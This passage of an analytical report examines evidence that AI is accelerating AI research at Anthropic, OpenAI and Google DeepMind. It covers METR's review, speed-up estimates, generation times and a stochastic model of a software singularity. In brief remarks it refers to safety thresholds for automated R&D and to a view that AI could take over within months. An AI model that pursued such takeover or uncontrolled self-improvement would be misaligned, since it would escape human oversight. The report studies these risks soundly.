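METR describes its 80% figure as a guess. Lifland and colleagues used it to derive the 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up behind their November forecast. One way to get that number is to take 80% of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

AI that leads research cannot have started the acceleration. The index began to rise faster in October 2025, and in February 2026, by Anthropic's measure, Claude was leading less than 1% of the company's research and development work. AI that helps people write code might have started it, though METR thinks other factors probably also influenced what happened in late 2025. The 80% figure applies to the acceleration as it stood in October 2026, when Claude was doing much more.

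*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, holding Anthropic back. This weakens the bottleneck objections as descriptions of 2026, but a bottleneck that appears only when AI does most of the research would not have shown up yet.

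#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its chips between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

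Readers therefore have to take the central judgment largely on trust. They have some reason to do so, because METR criticised Anthropic in the same week. In August, Anthropic had published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration.

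The difference between "almost two" and "two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), meeting it requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that automated research be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, thinks the evidence shows that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold but agreeing with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

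The study measures progress on well-specified tasks, meaning ones that software or another model can grade. The best models also score near the top on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so differences between new models are getting harder to measure. METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research

新智元 reports that Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. After the early jump, the share grew by four or five percentage points a month, with no sign of further acceleration by August. The share is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes, because a company could hand over many tasks that were never slowing it down.

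Code output is an older measure with a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the increase implied for a researcher's total output. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that output, assuming each line of code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the result depends mostly on the one about code quality.

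Workers' estimates are similar. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

In the formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, doubling every researcher's output would give about 1.5 times the progress on the same chips, and getting 1.7 times the progress would take about 2.6 times the output. Kwa's and the survey's estimates are therefore compatible with AI contributing a lot at Anthropic, but under this formula they would have to be somewhat higher to explain all of the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer.

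OpenAI publishes more detail about what its agents do. Until June 2026, its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot. Requests for technical help fell in one of its main internal channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came.

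The agents still often needed people for longer tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote, although every category of research work grew.

The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks comes from the company's follow-up report of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In the same report, the agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. By then, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

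These percentages affect the interval between generations in different ways. An agent that monitors training can catch a fault at night and save hours of repair time, which shortens the run slightly, but it cannot speed up the remaining calculations. The success rate is low on the code for running models, where a delay holds up all later work because researchers cannot use a new model until that code works.

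### Google DeepMind's contrary evidence

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in October 2026 and did not find it. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater organisational investment.

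That is hard to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's remark in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He is well placed to know, since Google had put him in charge of developing the Gemini models. But the October finding was based on an index and a count of code changes, while he gave no measurement in his interview. He may have meant self-improvement in a broader sense, such as Ord's definition, which includes AI that filters training data or grades answers even if research as a whole goes no faster. He may also have been describing work done after October. Until Google publishes evidence for his claim, the measured result deserves more weight.

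Google's result is good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly speeding up its progress, but weaker evidence about what happens at Anthropic. A DeepMind employee told Axios in July that the company had not made coding agents a priority while it was defending its search business from ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Google may have been late to adopt the tools that sped up progress elsewhere, or Anthropic may have credited AI with progress that had another cause.

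If the reported dates are right, Google took Gemini 4 from the start of pretraining to release in about three and a half months while measuring no speed-up in its research. A large supply of chips and a determined organisation may be enough for a lead time that short.

### What the dates reveal about generation time

METR's appendix comes closest to showing the loop from the inside. 新智元 reports that it lists three recent models Anthropic had not released. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, about four points above Opus 5.5. It may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4 and which Anthropic released four days after METR's report.

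Anthropic was therefore finishing a model every five or six weeks. If each one took three months or more to pretrain, as Chan and colleagues say of current runs, the company must have been working on several at once. Then Model 2 was finished too late to influence Model 4's architecture or pretraining text, though it could have helped with post-training. How often a company finishes models is no better a guide to the generation time than how often it releases them.

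The release dates put an upper limit on one turn of the loop, loosely defined. Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Fable 5, which scored about nine points higher, was on sale by 12 June, judging by the length of its suspension. If Mythos Preview helped with any part of Fable 5's development, and the researchers switched to Fable 5 no later than its public launch, that turn took at most about three and a half months. Anthropic has not said what Mythos Preview contributed, but it probably contributed something, since Claude was leading 12% of the company's research work in May.

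The forecasts are about cycles in which AI does most of the research behind its successor. By October 2026, no company had shown that it had completed such a cycle. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August, and the intervals between generations observed so far come from companies where people still made most of the decisions that one stage of the cycle has to wait for.

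Anthropic presumably has the dates that would give a better answer, including when it fixed each design, when each stage of training ended and when its researchers changed models. METR saw internal data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its public report doesn't give separate acceleration figures for them.

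## How wide the uncertainty is, and what drives it

If Anthropic published its internal dates, outsiders could calculate how long its recent generations took, but forecasts of later generations would still differ. Forecasters define a generation differently, use models with different structures and inputs, and make different assumptions about what companies and governments will choose to do. More data would help resolve only some of these differences.

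### What more data could settle

No measurement can decide what should count as a generation. In the invented year of seven systems, the average interval ranged from 2.4 to 12 months depending on the definition. A forecast's score likewise depends on how it is calculated. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at 58–66% of the scenario's pace when they averaged over categories of prediction, and at 75% (mean) or 84% (median) when they used individual predictions. In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, and in November it placed reality five months ahead of the scenario, judging only by how much AI was speeding up progress. Forecasters can remove this kind of disagreement by stating their definitions, without collecting new data.

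Data would help most in estimating the parameters. Companies could disclose how long each stage takes, and experiments could narrow the estimates of r, which still range from well below 1 to above 2. But a value measured today may later be too high, because r is likely to fall as the easy gains run out.

The form of the model is harder to test, because rival models can fit the same history. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If progress instead continues at twice the old rate, that year produces two years' worth of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes another structural assumption. The AI Futures Model assumes that more AI research is enough to get from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything, whereas many sceptics expect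 that step to be delayed until data from other fields is available. METR's report contains no evidence on that point.

Some forecasters adjust for such errors by hand. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August forecast, worried that real research has more sequential steps than the model includes. He therefore gave a 25% chance that the period between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI must last at least six months, whatever the simulation produced.

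Stated ranges often leave out people's choices. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from a law or a voluntary pause. Yet choices can matter as much as r. Li and colleagues use the standard growth model, with Chan and colleagues' central values, to calculate the effect of a company moving part of its AI workforce from capabilities research to other work. Moving half of it permanently would make the singularity take about 2.6 times as long to arrive. Moving a growing share, 47% by the time software is ten times better and 85% by the time it is a thousand times better, would prevent the singularity and leave steady exponential growth. Such decisions can't be measured before anyone makes them, though published commitments make some easier to predict.

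### Adding chance to the growth model

Even someone who knew every parameter could not name an exact date if discoveries arrive at random. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published in October 2026, Li and colleagues work out how much this matters. They replace the smooth improvement of the standard model with separate ideas. Each idea multiplies the quality of software by 1 + h. The wait for the next idea is random, with the same chance of ending on any given day however long researchers have already waited. After each idea, the average wait shrinks by a factor of

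ρ = (1 + h)^(λ − β).

The date of the singularity is the sum of all the waits,

date = (e₀ + e₁/ρ + e₂/ρ² + …) ÷ q₀,

where q₀ is the average number of ideas per month at the start and each e is an independent random number with an average of 1.

If r is above 1, the sum is always finite, and if r is 1 or less, it never is. Chance therefore affects when the singularity comes but not whether it comes. The standard deviation of the date, as a fraction of its average, is

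√((ρ − 1) ÷ (ρ + 1)).

This fraction is small when progress consists of many small ideas, because lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel out, and large when progress depends on a few big ones. The illustrations below use Chan and colleagues' central values and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. If chance played no role, the singularity would come after 16.7 months.

| Gain from each idea | Average date | 90% range | Chance within a year |
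|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Li and colleagues stress that these figures, which leave out any deployment delay, are not forecasts. The figures do show that large steps make both very early and very late dates more likely.

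The same randomness applies to single intervals. If each doubling of software counted as a generation, the first would take 4.5 months on average, with a 90% range from about a week to more than 13 months. Real generations should vary less, because each has several stages, some with a minimum length. For example, if the interval were the sum of three random waits of equal average length, its standard deviation would fall from 100% of the average to 58%.

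As the event approaches, the forecast stays just as uncertain relative to the time remaining. With ideas that double software quality, the remaining time always has a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times the current average doubling time. When doublings take a month on average, that means roughly two to seven months. If a safety measure takes twelve months to prepare and must have a 95% chance of being ready in time, work on it has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. The illustration begins with doublings of 4.5 months, so even work started at the beginning would be too late to meet that requirement.

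All of this assumes that r is known. Uncertainty about r can move the date by decades, compared with months or a few years for chance. When Li and colleagues draw r from a distribution matching one published 90% interval, 0.73 to 2.09, the singularity happens in 74% of cases. Among those cases the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long waits.

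### Why a short record says little

Earlier ideas speed up later ones only slightly, so acceleration is hard to see at first. The effect accumulates, and in the detection test that Li and colleagues analyse, the evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas. Half of a sufficiently long record therefore contains only about an eighth of the evidence. For small ideas, the number an observer needs for a 5% risk of error is approximately

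3.19 ÷ (ln ρ)^(2/3).

If each idea is worth 10%, the exact calculation gives 30 ideas, which take about eleven months to arrive and leave an average of five and a half months before the singularity. If each idea is worth a factor of ten, five ideas are enough, but they take about two years to arrive and leave little more than a week.

An observer who did not know the starting rate of ideas would probably need about 59% more ideas, although Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no record of fixed length would be long enough to detect it.

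Anthropic's record is much shorter than the ideal one and can be interpreted in several ways. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of the company's capability scores without its trend lines. A single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points well. Because two of the unreleased models share dates with public models, dprkay also suspects that they are different checkpoints of networks Anthropic had already released. If so, the graph contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

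Large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than AI labour, could explain why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, responded to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and had then continued at a nearly constant rate. Anthropic's speedup could be the same effect, arriving later. This is a serious alternative, though Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before its trend changed. If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate, whereas if AI labour caused it, progress should keep accelerating as AI takes on more of the work.

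### A forecast that failed within three months

The AI Futures Model is a rare case where a stated range can be checked against events. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's settings for the model, the most aggressive of the three authors', implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that the speed-up was 1.7-fold.

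They looked for the cause in both the model's parameters and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One clue is that in the median simulation among those that did reach 1.7-fold by November, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September, which is higher than the group's simple extrapolation put it. If the rest of the model is right, AI may already choose experiments about as well as a typical researcher.

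The AI Futures Project had listed several related weaknesses in August. Halstead noted that the forecast did not use research taste to judge how close automation was, although Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on some research tasks in preliminary tests. He also wrote that the model's input data dated from the previous December, and that progress in 2026 might be unusually fast because of a rumoured backlog of pretraining gains.

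The error might also lie in the 1.7 figure, which nobody measured directly and depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers many more chips for experiments as AI made the researchers more productive. If the chip supply had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt.

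Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports behind some explanations of the acceleration. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached twelvefold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than losing its frontier models. OpenAI's researchers valued frontier AI much less. The median researcher there would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its chips, to use it instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a 1.3-fold speed-up of each researcher's work, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

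If the true figure were 1.1, there would have been no surprise for the August model to explain. But multiplying 1.1 by the 1.24 for extra chips gives an acceleration of less than 1.4-fold, near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and well below its central estimate. Tadepalli accepts that AI's true contribution was probably somewhat larger. The survey also covers a different company and leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed. His objections give good reason to doubt the 1.7 figure, but they don't show that the true figure is 1.1.

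Taken at face value, one miss at 4% is weak evidence of a bad method, since a calibrated forecaster should see about one such miss in every 25 forecasts. But it should lower confidence in the August range. For example, a reader might have been 80% sure that the August range was sound and 20% sure that a wider range, which gave this outcome a 20% chance, was better. By Bayes' rule, that reader should now be at most 44% sure of the August range.

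The forecasters' corrections for August were also mostly in the wrong direction. Lifland moved his forecast for the automated coder later to allow for unknown mistakes, because a similar correction had worked well with the AI 2027 model. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model because three methods agreed on the date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

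According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters, AI experts and the public also expected slower progress than occurred over the preceding 18 months, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But moving every forecast date earlier would be a mistake. In AI 2027, the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are 111 times as long as in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as in Google's, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). The scenario could therefore underestimate how much AI speeds up research and greatly overestimate the length of real tasks AI can do alone.

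Widening ranges at both ends is sensible, especially when they come from a single model. People who read METR's report closely still disagreed widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

### A worked range for the generation time

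The table uses a simple sum, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, to show how uncertainty about each stage affects the interval between generations. It assumes that every generation involves a new pretraining run and that each stage starts only after the previous one ends.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research before the design is fixed | 7 days | 60 days | 270 days |
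| Training | 30 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| Wait before internal use | 1 day | 14 days | 90 days |
| **Generation time** | **38 days** | **194 days** | **540 days** |
| **Generations per year** | **9.6** | **1.9** | **0.7** |
| Longest stage | training (79%) | training (62%) | research (50%) |

The research figures are guesses, because no company has published how long this stage takes. The low figure assumes that AI does nearly all the work, and the high figure assumes that people still make most decisions. For training, the low case is thirty days, which would be enough for 10²⁶ operations at Grok 3's rate and a few days of post-training. The middle case has three months of pretraining and one of post-training, and the high case has three months of each. The low wait is the length of Mythos Preview's 24-hour review, the middle one is Anthropic's trial period, and the high one is the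 upper end of Amodei's initial proposal.

The high total is 14 times the low one. At the low end, more AI researchers would barely help, since removing the research stage entirely would save only a week. At the high end, faster research could save up to nine months. Changing one stage at a time, with the others at their middle values, gives a narrower range:

| Stage changed | Generation time at its low value | At its high value |
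|---|---|---|
| Research | 141 days | 404 days |
| Training | 104 days | 254 days |
| Wait | 181 days | 270 days |

Shortening training lowers the middle estimate most, and lengthening research raises it most. If the three values for each stage were equally likely and the stages were independent, all three stages would have their low values in only 1 of 27 cases. But the stages are linked. The same AI might speed up both research and training, which would make the extreme totals more likely. Very short generations might also lead governments to require longer waits, which would make the lowest total less likely.

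How a generation is defined can matter as much as how long its stages take. In the low case, counting a ten-day round of post-training as a generation, instead of requiring 30 days of training, would cut the generation time from 38 days to 18 and raise the number of generations from 9.6 a year to about 20. Choosing to wait 90 days instead of one in the original low case would have the opposite effect, raising the generation time to 127 days and cutting the number of generations to 2.9 a year. The wait would then be by far the longest stage. In the high case, cutting the wait to one day would shorten the generation time by only 16%.
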